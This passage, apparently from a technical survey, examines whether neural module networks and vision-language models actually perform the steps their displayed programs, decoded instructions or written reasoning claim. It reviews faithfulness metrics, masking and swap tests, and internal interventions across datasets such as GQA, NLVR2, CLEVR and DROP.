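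All these controls concern how the decoder gets its words. Even if LRTA's decoder beat every one of them, the engine could still be using a different part of the vector from the one the decoder reads. A more direct comparison would use the 6.9% of validation questions that LRTA answers wrongly even with gold scene graphs. In some of these, the engine will have selected the wrong nodes. If the text describes the nodes the engine selected, it reflects the vector's effect on the engine, but if it still gives the gold instruction, it describes what the engine should have done.

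## Do trained modules do what their names say?

A correct instruction helps a reader only if the module that receives it carries it out. Function names, unlike vectors, don't need to be translated, but a module called "find" can still learn to do something else. Early papers mostly judged this from a few pictures. Johnson and colleagues swapped single functions in a program, such as "left" for "right", and saw both the answer and the highlighted region change. They concluded that the modules "do in fact perform their intended functions". In 2020, Subramanian and colleagues checked such claims by comparing the outputs of individual modules with boxes people had drawn.

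### Checking modules against hand-drawn boxes

The visual part of the study uses NLVR2, in which a system judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and checks whether the two numbers are equal. An object detector proposes 36 boxes per photograph, and LXMERT turns the boxes and the words into vectors. The "find" module gives each box a probability of containing a dog. The "filter" module scores each box for "black" and multiplies that score by the probability from "find", so boxes that "find" ruled out remain excluded. Two other modules also select boxes. The "with-relation" module keeps objects that stand in some relation to others, and "relocate" moves from one object to another, such as from a dog to its tongue.

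Subramanian and colleagues gave the network gold programs, including the words each module should attend to, so parser mistakes cannot explain a module's wrong output. They generated the programs automatically from step-by-step breakdowns written by crowd workers, which gave 26,311 training examples and 5,772 development examples. For 536 of the development examples, experts drew the correct boxes for every step that uses one of these four modules.

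A drawn box rarely coincides exactly with one from the detector. Two boxes therefore count as a match if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is above 0.5. A module "selects" a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{selected boxes that match a drawn box}}{\text{selected boxes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{drawn boxes that match a selected box}}{\text{drawn boxes}}$$

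$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the sentence is "There are two black dogs", and the photographs show four dogs, two of them black. If "find" selects only the two black dogs instead of all four, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The "filter" module receives these two boxes, keeps both and has an F1 of 1. The count is two and the answer is correct, so the error appears only in the score for "find".

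Subramanian and colleagues calculated F1 for each example and averaged the results. Even perfect modules would score only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no box that matches an annotated one.

### Right answers from unfaithful modules

The most accurate modular network answered 71.2% of the examples correctly, almost as many as LXMERT without modules (71.7%). Its faithfulness F1 was 0.11. Average precision and average recall were both 0.39, so the two were seldom high on the same example. Across all examples together, only 7% of the boxes its modules selected matched a drawn box. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet the counting module produced the correct number, three.

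One cause is that "find" can also do the filtering meant for "filter". Its vector for "dogs" comes from LXMERT, which processes the whole sentence, so the vector can also carry information about "black". Subramanian and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "All the dogs are black" and two dogs, one of which is not black. The "find" module misses the dog that is not black, but the network correctly answers "false". If "find" had discarded that dog completely, the counts of dogs and of black dogs would both have been one, and the answer would have been "true". Some information about the dog must have reached the later steps, perhaps through a probability below the 0.5 cutoff.

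The counting module can also do the work of both. The version in the most accurate network, Layer-count, receives the boxes' feature vectors $v_i$ as well as their probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{count} = \mathrm{FF}_1\Big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(\mathrm{FF}_2\big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i v_i\big)\big)\Big)$$

$\mathrm{FF}_1$ and $\mathrm{FF}_2$ are small networks. LXMERT computes the feature vectors from the photographs and the sentence together, so the vectors may already indicate which boxes fit the description. Layer-count can then learn to find, filter and count by itself. Training rewards only the final "true" or "false", so it does little to correct the earlier modules once Layer-count can work without them.

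### What the remedies cost

Subramanian and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting what the modules could do and by giving them more supervision.

| Network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | find | filter | with-relation | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
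| Graph-count, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Graph-count, pretrained on GQA | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Upper bound | – | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Sum-count adds up the boxes' probabilities. It has no learned parameters, so it can't learn to do the work of other steps, but it counts a dog twice if two boxes cover it. It also counts one dog when 20 boxes each have a probability of 5%. Sum-count raised F1 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Graph-count uses fewer than 300 learned parameters to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It had the same F1 and recovered 1.2 of the lost points.

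The next remedy removes sentence context by blanking out every word that a module should not attend to before LXMERT processes the sentence for that module. In one example, "find[llamas]" originally selected none of the llamas, presumably because the vector also contained "eating" and none of them was eating. Without the context, the module selected them. This change raised F1 by 0.05 but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, so the network had probably been using the context to answer.

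Before training on NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues pretrained the "find" and "filter" modules on GQA questions that need only those two, such as "Are there any red cars?" GQA's images come with annotated objects, so the modules could be trained on which boxes to select. This pretraining raised F1 by 0.08 without reducing accuracy. Combining it with the context-free words raised F1 by 0.19, more than the two separate gains combined. The resulting network was 2.5 points less accurate than the one with Layer-count, and its F1 was only about half the upper bound. The "relocate" module did not benefit, perhaps because the pretraining questions never use it.

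The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) describes a trade-off in which restricted modules are easier to trace but have less capacity, while supervised modules need additional annotations.

### Poor vision also lowers the score

A module also loses points when it looks for the right thing but fails to recognise it. The "find" module averaged an F1 of 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for toilet paper rolls and 0.05 for safety pins. Objects such as water and grass are hard to draw a box around. The low scores for "relocate" may partly reflect small objects, since the boxes drawn for it cover 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for "find".

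If "find[safety pin]" selects a button, the trace serves its purpose by showing the reader where the mistake happened. But if "find[dogs]" selects only the black dogs because it also performs the next step, its name misleads the reader about what the module does.

Comparing the networks helps to distinguish merged steps from poor vision. All the networks use the same detector and the same pretrained LXMERT, so poor vision alone is unlikely to explain the increase from 0.11 to 0.28 when only the counting module changes. Removing sentence context doesn't obviously improve vision either. The gain from pretraining is ambiguous, because a module trained on labelled boxes learns to recognise objects as well as to stick to its own step. A more direct test would run "find[dogs]" on the same photograph twice, once with a sentence about dogs and once with a sentence about black dogs. A module that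 misses the white dog only in the second case is merging steps, while one that misses it in both cases probably has a vision problem.

The score also depends on how it is calculated. Subramanian and colleagues report several alternatives in their appendix, including one that ignores any selected box that overlaps a drawn one, but not enough to match.

| Method of scoring | Layer-count | Graph-count with both remedies | Upper bound |
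|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| All boxes pooled | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over uses of each module | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Average over examples, no penalty for near misses | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The network with both remedies scores highest every time, but the gap ranges from 0.16 to 0.37, so the ranking is more reliable than any single value. An F1 of 0.11 does not mean that modules performed their named functions 11% of the time.

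### A high score can hide a wrong meaning

The metric can also give scores that are too high, because it compares outputs only on the test images. For example, in the training images of CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR with restricted colours, every cube is grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. A network can therefore tell a cube from a cylinder by colour alone. On test images with the same colour restrictions, a module that did so would select the right objects and get a high faithfulness score.

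The error appears only when the colours change. The accuracy of Johnson and colleagues' system fell from 96.6% to 73.7% when cubes and cylinders swapped colours. On questions about shape or colour, the system did no better than a simpler network without modules.

Johnson and colleagues then trained the system further on 30,000 questions about 3,000 images with the swapped colours. Accuracy on these images rose to 92.7%, but accuracy on the original ones fell to 76.1%. The modules may have replaced one link between colour and shape with the opposite one, while the function names stayed the same. Johnson and colleagues expect that training on both kinds of images would reduce the drop in accuracy on the original ones.

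Agreement with drawn boxes also doesn't show whether the later steps use the selected objects. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) tests more directly whether a system uses the relevant objects. It runs the system on all the objects in an image, on just the relevant ones, and on just the irrelevant ones. The system passes on a question if its answer stays the same with just the relevant objects and changes with just the irrelevant ones. The test works for systems without modules, but it can't show which module in a modular system used the objects.

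### Better results on synthetic images

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found much more faithful modules in *CLEVR-Ref+*, a year before the NLVR2 study. They used CLEVR's images but replaced the questions with descriptions, such as "The green cylinders to the left of the brown sphere". The system has to mark the objects that fit. Liu and colleagues added a final module, Segment, to the design of Johnson and colleagues. It turns the preceding module's output into a mask over the image.

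After training, Liu and colleagues attached Segment to every intermediate module and compared the masks with the correct objects for each step. The overlap remained high except after "Unique", a module that should pass on the one object it receives. There, intersection over union fell by 0.66 on average, and the mask often covered roughly everything except that object. The mask was correct again one module later. They suggest that "Unique" had learned to prepare the input for the next module, and they regard the overall result as the first direct, quantitative proof that modules behave as intended.

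CLEVR's objects are easy to recognise, but the training probably matters too. A mask gives much more information about the right computation than "true" or "false" does. Some descriptions are also so short that their final answer is an intermediate step in a longer description. "The cyan cubes", for example, ends with a filter, so training on it directly corrects that filter's output.

This may also explain the exception. In Liu and colleagues' templates, only modules for relations and shared properties can follow "Unique", so Segment never received the output of "Unique" in training. The strange masks may come from Segment decoding an unfamiliar input incorrectly. That input must still contain the correct object in some form, because the next module recovers it. A mask from Segment is a decoded trace, so, as with LRTA's text, it is unclear whether the decoder and the next step use the same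 information.

Liu and colleagues also tested 10,000 descriptions that fit nothing in the image. The system left the mask empty slightly more than a quarter of the time, which is impressive given that training included no such cases. The rest of the time, it marked at least a few pixels for objects that didn't exist.

### The same problem in text

Subramanian and colleagues repeated their test on DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, many of them on football games. Here a module spreads its attention over the words of the passage. For "find[touchdown run]", the attention should fall on every touchdown run in the report. The authors labelled the correct phrases for 215 questions and scored each module with

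$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j$$

where $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the correct phrases and $p_j$ is the attention on word $j$. Lower is better. The attention adds up to one, so a module that divides it perfectly among three phrases still scores about 3.3 with natural logarithms. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing systems on the same questions.

Training some modules on automatically extracted numbers and dates improved the faithfulness score, where lower is better, from 11.2 to 6.5. Answer F1 also rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In another comparison, removing a module that could answer directly from the passage improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

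Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, later used the same metric to test another remedy. When a question asked for the longest field goal, they found that "find[field goal]" often selected only the longest one, leaving nothing for the next module to do. They therefore paired questions that share a step and penalised any difference between the two outputs of that step, $p$ and $p'$:

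$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p') + D_{KL}(p' \,\|\, p)$$

They also constructed new questions, such as "What were the field goals?", and used them in pairs without supplying the answers. With all kinds of pairs combined, the faithfulness score fell from 46.3 to 13.0 and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. (Their questions differ from those of Subramanian and colleagues, so 46.3 isn't comparable with 11.2.)

But consistency alone doesn't guarantee the right meaning. In a smaller experiment, Gupta and colleagues used questions about the longest item, the shortest item and the number of items. When they paired the constructed questions only with those about the longest item and the number, the score (lower is better) hardly improved, from 110.4 to 99.2. The network could avoid the penalty by selecting only the longest field goal for "What were the field goals?" as well. Once they added questions about the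 shortest item, selecting the same single field goal no longer worked for every question. The score fell to 25.9, and F1 on counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8.

Researchers could try the same approach on photographs. A question about the black dogs in a picture and a question about the white dogs share the step "find[dogs]", so a module that selected only the dogs of the colour in the question would give different outputs for the two questions.

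### Do faithful modules generalise better?

Subramanian and colleagues found that more faithful networks were no better at handling new kinds of programs on NLVR2, although modules that each do only their own job might be expected to work in new combinations. The test programs were longer than those in training, used "filter" more often, or combined "filter" and "with-relation" for the first time. The least faithful network, which used Layer-count, tended to do best.

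The result was the opposite on DROP, where supervising the module outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3 with gold programs. The training questions required finding a maximum or checking whether one value was greater than another, while the test questions required finding a minimum or checking whether one value was less than another.

The shortcut may fail on the new DROP questions but still work on the new NLVR2 sentences. If an earlier module has learned to pass on only the largest number, a later module that looks for the smallest never receives it. On NLVR2, Layer-count can still use features that combine the photographs with the sentence, so an unfamiliar program may matter less. Gupta and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When the network received gold programs, their paired training raised F1 from 59.7 to 71.5 on programs that took a maximum or minimum after a filter, a combination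 not seen in training.

In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) found that modules can fail in new combinations even when the program is correct. They wrote new types of CLEVR questions from familiar parts. One type asks how many objects fit either of two descriptions, such as "a cube" or "a cylinder as big as the red object". Given the correct programs, modules of the kind that Johnson and colleagues used answered 44.8% of these questions correctly. Their accuracy on the six other types ranged from 47.9% to 98.1%.

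Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the modules passed too many numbers to one another, and designed modules that output a single vector instead of a grid. Accuracy on the same type of question rose to 91.5%, but the new design makes the steps harder to check because a vector without positions can't be displayed as a map of the selected objects. Separating the modules further did not help. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) reports 70.3% accuracy for a version in which groups of modules process the image separately.

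Restricting what each step can do helped more in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020). Its system learns only from answers and combines the parts of a question with four operations. One is a flexible visual operation, and the others are simpler, such as keeping the objects that two sets share. The full system scored 96.1% on the CLOSURE questions. Two changes lowered that score, but did not noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary CLEVR questions. Using the visual operation alone lowered it to 83.8%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 99.0%. Adding sentence context to the words lowered it to 87.5%, although this result varied greatly between runs.

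The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that faithful systems are more accurate or generalise better. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied a different kind of system, which uses images as part of its written reasoning, and found no consistent relationship between faithfulness and accuracy.

### Recent systems rarely score the steps

Later visual systems have supervised their modules more heavily but have not always measured the effect on each module. In *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023) trained modules on GQA, using the correct outputs for many of the steps as training targets. Early in training, a module usually receives the correct output of the previous step as its input, and later it increasingly receives the predicted one. This should discourage modules from relying on one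 another's mistakes. Aissa and colleagues report answer accuracy but judged the intermediate outputs by looking at examples.

In systems where a language model writes the program, the modules are large vision models that can already do their jobs before anyone assembles them. Further training on final answers can still change what they do. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* trains such modules by calculating the probability of the final answer from the probabilities at each step. One of its questions is "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?" The program asks about each object separately, which gives

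$$P(\text{yes}) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{laptop}})(1 - p_{\text{chair}})$$

If the correct answer is "yes", training increases the probability of being plastic for both the laptop and the chair, whichever one is actually plastic. In this example, the laptop's probability correctly rose from 0.30 to 0.99. But training on this answer alone would also have reinforced a wrong increase for the chair, which only other questions could correct.

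The training raised accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7% on GQA and from 73.6% to 81.2% on NLVR2. There is some evidence that the modules learned reusable skills. After training on GQA, a version with a newer vision model improved by 4.1 points on another dataset, compared with 1.7 points for the same vision model trained without programs. However, answer accuracy is not very sensitive to what the modules learn from each program. Deliberately corrupting a fifth of the training programs, for example by giving modules the wrong inputs, lowered accuracy on GQA by only 0.1 points.

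The paper also inspects 100 examples from each dataset and traces most wrong answers to the vision models, not the programs. This check can catch a module whose mistake changes the answer, but it would miss a "find" module that should select all the dogs but selects only the black ones, if the next step would have removed the others anyway.

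## What happens when the question, the instruction or the text is changed?

Someone reading a trace can spot a step that looks wrong, but cannot tell whether the answer depended on it. For the hamburger question, the instruction "Relate: girl, holding", the selected girl and the answer "tray" all come from the same question, so they would usually appear together even if the instruction had no influence on the answer. To test for that influence, a researcher has to change only the instruction and run the system again.

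Replacing a word is more informative than deleting it. If deleting "left" makes the answer worse, the system depended on that word, but it is unclear how. If the researcher replaces "left" with "right", they can work out in advance what the new answer should be. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives an example with a vision-language model, which is a language model that also processes images. The researcher gives the model a picture of a Canadian flag and asks for the country's capital, then replaces the model's internal representation of the country with one taken from a picture of the Australian flag. If the answer changes from "Ottawa" to "Canberra", the representation influenced which capital the model named. Any other wrong answer could mean only that the replacement had damaged the model.

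Any of these tests could lower accuracy simply by disrupting the model, so they need a comparison. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) overwrites the internal states from which a probe can read a diagram's properties, then overwrites randomly chosen states to see whether accuracy falls as much.

### Masking words in the question

Liang and colleagues tested LRTA by replacing words in the questions with a placeholder, called a mask token, and measuring how far accuracy fell. In one version they masked verbs and prepositions, which express most relations, and in another they masked attributes such as "red". They expected a system that understands these words to do much worse without them. Wan and colleagues later repeated the test with LRRA.

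| System | Questions | Unchanged | Verbs and prepositions masked | Attributes masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | testdev | 56.20% | 36.77% | 46.79% |
| LRTA | testdev | 54.48% | 28.28% | 33.45% |
| LXMERT | validation | 64.30% | 59.90% | 55.06% |
| LRTA | validation | 62.79% | 46.12% | 46.22% |
| LXMERT, run by Wan and colleagues | testdev | 55.49% | 37.16% | 47.42% |
| LRRA | testdev | 57.15% | 29.39% | 35.80% |

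LRTA's performance dropped more than LXMERT's in every comparison, and Liang and colleagues conclude that LRTA makes "a step towards truly understanding the question". The drop shows that LRTA depends on the masked words or on something that masking them disturbs. But a system that handles masks poorly would also have a large drop. LXMERT was pretrained partly to guess masked words from the rest of the sentence and the picture, while LRTA's parser started from random weights and had probably never processed a mask before.

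LRTA's lowest score, 28.28% on testdev, supports this explanation. It is about what a system would get by guessing from how common each answer is (28.93%), even though the masked questions still contain useful words. The hamburger question would keep at least "red object", "girl" and "hamburger", and a person looking at the picture could probably still find the tray. LXMERT scored 36.77% with the same words, so the masks seem to have disrupted LRTA's parsing of the whole question. The disruption was milder on the validation questions, where LRTA scored 46.12%.

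LXMERT's results also differ between the two sets of questions. Masking verbs and prepositions lowered its score by 19.4 points on testdev but only 4.4 on validation. The size of the drop is therefore a doubtful measure of understanding, because it would mean that LXMERT understands relations far better in one set of GQA questions than in the other. Liang and colleagues describe the two patterns as similar and don't explain the difference.

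Two more checks would have made the test more convincing. Masking words that hardly matter, such as "the", would show how much damage the masks do by themselves. Replacing "left" with "right" would avoid masks and give each changed question a new correct answer.

Wan and colleagues repeated the test and concluded instead that relations matter more than attributes for complicated questions. LRRA lost about 28 points when verbs and prepositions were masked, and 21 when attributes were masked. But the two versions mask different numbers of words, and verbs and prepositions do more than express relations. The conclusion also doesn't fit Liang and colleagues' validation results, in which LRTA lost almost the same amount both times (16.7 and 16.6 points) and LXMERT lost more when attributes were masked.

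Liang and colleagues did not test the decoder with their masked questions, but doing so would be useful. Suppose that "holding" is masked in the hamburger question and the decoder still prints "Relate: girl, holding". The word can't have come from the question. Either the decoder printed the usual phrase, or the parser filled in the usual relation and passed it to the engine too. A picture with one girl holding the hamburger and another standing next to it would help distinguish these explanations, because the engine should reliably select the girl holding it only if the second is correct. Liang and colleagues released their masked questions, so this test would take little extra work.

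### Asking the same thing in another way

A researcher can also change the wording without removing any information. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two versions of a photograph that differed in one detail, such as the colour of an object. They asked each model whether the pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. A model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to both.

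Claude 4.5 Haiku contradicted itself on 16.5% of the easy pairs and 37.5% of the hard ones, and GPT-4o on 5.0% and 22.8%. Lv and colleagues suggest that models guess when they can't see the difference. However, seven of the nine open models in their table contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs than on easy ones. For InternVL2.5-8B, the rate fell from 32.5% to 12.5%. These models may have missed the difference and treated the pictures as identical both times, which would make their answers consistent but wrong.

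The same idea would work for a modular system. "Is the tray to the left of the girl?" and "Is the girl to the right of the tray?" need different instructions but have the same answer. If the system displays a correct program for each and gives conflicting answers about the same scene graph, it can't have followed both programs.

### Swapping and removing instructions

In the module swaps mentioned earlier, Johnson and colleagues changed one function in the program, such as "purple" to "blue" or "and" to "or", and left the image alone. This is a good design because each new program has its own correct answer, which is easy to compute from CLEVR's scene graphs. They could have made thousands of swaps and reported how often the system gave the new correct answer, but they show only a few selected images and give no overall score.

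The score would probably have been high, given the system's accuracy on CLEVR, where many questions differ by a single function. But even a perfect score wouldn't fully establish what the modules do. In CLEVR-CoGenT's training images, cubes and cylinders never share a colour, so swapping "purple" for "blue" could correctly move the selection from a cylinder to a cube even if the modules were detecting shape rather than colour.

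GraphVQA lost only about 4.5 points of accuracy when Liang and colleagues removed the instruction vectors from its engine. Its GQA consistency score, which measures whether answers to related questions agree, fell from 95.44% to 90.21%. Networks that received only the questions or only the scene graphs scored 41.07% and 19.63% respectively, so the version without instruction vectors was still combining the two. It could do this through the question summary in the final classifier.

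Because this experiment compares two separately trained networks, it shows how well a network can learn to answer without instruction vectors, not how much the trained GraphVQA relies on them. A network trained without the vectors has to learn to use the question summary as fully as possible. GraphVQA may never have learned to do that, and might score far below 85.70% if its vectors were removed after training. A more direct test would give the trained GraphVQA the instruction vectors from a different question and keep the original question summary. If the answers then suited the other question, the vectors would be determining them.

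### Changing the written reasoning

Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike LRTA's decoded text, this reasoning can influence what follows, and researchers can measure how much influence it has.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* changes either the written reasoning or the image crop in DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that write some reasoning, zoom in on part of the image and then answer. To change the reasoning, GPT-4o inserted a single mistake, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. To change the crop, a different part of the image replaced the one the model had zoomed in on. The paper also describes a third model, trained to use its crops more, which received a reward when a separate model could answer the question from the crop alone, and a larger reward for small crops.

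The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V* Bench and two versions of HR-Bench, which consist of questions about details in high-resolution images.

| Model | V* Bench, text | V* Bench, crop | HR-Bench 4K, text | HR-Bench 4K, crop | HR-Bench 8K, text | HR-Bench 8K, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −13.25 | −0.75 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | −4.51 | −0.14 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
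| Model trained to use its crops | −17.80 | −3.66 | −17.80 | −0.63 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

The wrong crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. DeepEyes lost 1.05 points on V* Bench, which amounts to two of the 191 questions. Replacing the crops with random noise had similarly small effects. For most questions, therefore, the crop was not the basis of the answer. The extra training helped only a little. The model that received it lost 3.66 points on V* Bench, the only statistically significant overall effect of a wrong crop in the table.

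The design may exaggerate the contrast between text and crops, though. The inserted mistake points to a particular wrong answer, while a wrong crop only lacks the right information, and the model still has the full image. Text written after the crop also stays fixed, and it may already state what the crop showed. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Replacing a model's stored information about an image with that from another image moved its answers towards the other image, but only if the replacement came before the model had written out the relevant content. An unrelated replacement lowered accuracy by no more than about 1.2 points, so disruption alone does not explain the change in answers. A crop could likewise influence the answer through the text, even if replacing the crop afterwards has no effect.

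When GPT-4o inserted a mistake into the written reasoning, DeepEyes's answer usually didn't follow the altered text either. The model still answered about 76% of the V* Bench questions correctly, down from 89.00% originally. The paper presents these experiments as a diagnostic probe, not as strict proof of cause and effect.

### What would the model answer without the image?

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) asked ten vision-language models to describe how their answers depend on their inputs, then checked the descriptions by changing the inputs. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one of the four tasks, a model had to name a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster, and state which genres it would have named from the summary alone and from the poster alone.

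The models' output indicated that the summary alone would have led to the same genres in 77.4% of cases, but when Javadov and colleagues removed the poster, the genres stayed the same in only 45.1%. Each figure combines cases where only the summary was enough with cases where either input was. The output therefore greatly understated how much the poster mattered.

The models made the same kind of mistake in the other direction. Javadov and colleagues gave a model one of the two inputs and asked what it would answer if it had both. In the median setting, the models predicted that their genre answers would change for 9.6% of the films, but the answers changed for 70.1%. This is partly because any difference in the genres counted as a change, although a looser standard still gave 62.9%. Across all tasks, actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing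 input. In the other two, no answers changed.

The models were more reliable when they labelled their input insufficient than when they labelled it sufficient. After an "insufficient" label, adding the other input changed the predicted genres 77.6% of the time in the median setting. But the models gave this label for only 13.9% of the films whose predicted genres changed when the other input was added.

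The original prompt said that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint raised the expected changes on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0% for two models. Across several alternative wordings, actual changes still outnumbered expected ones in 52 of 64 combinations. Asking for a self-description also changed the models' answers and lowered the open models' task performance by a median of 3.6 points, so the descriptions don't apply perfectly to a model that is only answering questions.

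Javadov and colleagues stress that they tested behaviour, not internal computation. A model could predict all its answers correctly without revealing how it reached them. But if a model states that the image made no difference, and its answer changes when the image is removed, the statement is wrong about what the answer depended on.

### Removing an object inside the network

Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, changed a model's internal states and sorted the results by the operations in GQA's gold programs. They tested 500 questions for each of seven operations. For each question, they used the gold program and the scene graph to find the image region that mattered for the operation. In the hamburger question, this would be the region with the girl for one step and the tray for another. They then replaced that region's internal vectors with the average vector for the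 whole image, in one of the model's 36 layers at a time.

They measured the effect as

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \log p(a \mid I, q) - \log p(a \mid I, q;\ \text{object removed at layer } \ell)$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the correct answer and $\ell$ the layer. They report the largest effect across the layers. A value of 0.975 means that the probability of the correct answer fell to 38% of what it had been, and 0.214 means that it fell to 81%.

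| Operation | Accuracy | Effect when the model had been right | Effect when the model had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 60.4% | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| Relate | 44.8% | 0.894 | 1.116 |
| Verify | 86.4% | 1.134 | 0.995 |
| Choose | 89.4% | 0.310 | 0.281 |
| Filter | 90.0% | 0.214 | 0.217 |

For "select", the object mattered more when the model answered correctly, so many of its mistakes may come from failing to find or represent the object. For "filter" and "choose", the object mattered little, even though the model answered about 90% of these questions correctly. One "filter" question is "Is the bottle that is made of glass open or closed?" Displaying the gold program as an explanation of the model's answer would suggest that the model had found the bottle and checked what it was made of, which the experiment gives some reason to doubt. The program comes from GQA, not from the model,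 and the model may not have a separate step for filtering.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model answers "filter" and "choose" questions mainly from language patterns. Part of their evidence comes from replacing the images with plain grey or random noise. The model kept 66.4% of its original accuracy on "filter" questions and 51.1% on "choose" questions, compared with 32.0% on "relate" questions. The "choose" result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original accuracy was 89.4%, and 51.1% of that is about 46%. Questions such as "Is the chain black or yellow?" offer two options, so random guessing would do about as well.

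Gupta and colleagues also blocked the position where the model produces its answer from attending directly to the object. For "relate" questions, this had a larger effect when the model had been wrong (0.298) than when it had been right (0.164), mostly in the last eight layers. A positive value means that blocking access made the correct answer less likely, so access had been supporting the correct answer even when the model gave a different one. This contradicts their inference that access to the object "actively harms performance".

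The results come mainly from one model with three billion parameters. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the interventions on another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, the differences between right and wrong answers disappeared for "select" and "relate".

Removing an object shows whether the model's answer depends on it, but not which information about the object matters. Exchanging internal states between two runs can help identify that information. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs of images with different counts of something. It runs a model on both images with the same prompt, then moves the internal state at the end of the prompt from one run to the other, one layer at a time. If the state contains the count, the answer should move towards the other image's count. For 12 of the pairs, the paper repeats the exchange with an unrelated image that has the same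 count. If the effect is the same, the count probably caused it, rather than some other feature of the image.

### Three tests for a text decoder

Researchers could use similar changes to test whether a decoder like LRTA's leaves out anything the engine uses. No one appears to have published such a test on LRTA or any other VQA system that decodes instruction vectors into text. Three tests seem particularly useful, and all of them should compare the nodes the engine selects, not the final answers.

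**Encode the text again.** The tester turns the decoded text back into a vector and runs the engine on it. LRTA has no part that does this, so the tester would have to train an encoder $E$ on pairs of decoded texts and instruction vectors, without changing the rest of the system. If $D$ is LRTA's decoder, the new vector is

$$i'_m = E(D(i_m))$$

If the engine selects the same nodes for $i'_m$ as for $i_m$ on many varied pictures, the text contains what the engine needs. If it selects different nodes, the text may be missing something. In the earlier example with two girls, the encoder would receive only "Select: girl", without the hidden "hamburger", so the engine should select both girls.

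A bad encoder would also change the selections. The tester could check for this by looking at steps where the original selection already matched the text. If re-encoding changes many of those selections too, the encoder is probably at fault. The tester should also keep the decoder fixed while training the encoder. Training them together could produce a private code in which, for example, an odd word order stood for "hamburger".

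Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they gave Stack-NMN's displayed module all the weight. Liang and colleagues' experiment with gold instructions is less similar because they trained LRTA with those instructions, so the engine could adapt to them.

The closest parallels are in language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes systems that turn a model's internal state into an English description and the description back into a state. *VERS* (2026) decodes some of a model's states, edits the descriptions, and turns both versions back into vectors. The difference between the vectors is a direction, which it adds to the model's state at the start of new paragraphs. For comparison, it also builds a direction without any text. A tester could edit LRTA's text in the same way, changing "left" to "right" before encoding it. This would be a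 stronger test than encoding the original text, because the tester could predict the new selection.

**A tester can exchange vectors that have the same text.** This test needs no encoder. In the earlier comparison, the instructions for two questions, one about the girl with the hamburger and one about the girl with the ball, both start with "Select: girl". The tester runs the hamburger question but replaces its first instruction vector with the one from the ball question. If the engine then selects the girl with the ball, the vector contained information that the text omitted.

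The tester should also exchange vectors whose texts specify different nodes, because otherwise an engine that doesn't use its instructions would pass the test. The following invented results show how to interpret the combination.

| Selection changes when the texts are the same | Selection changes when the texts differ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | The text captures nearly all the differences that affect the engine |
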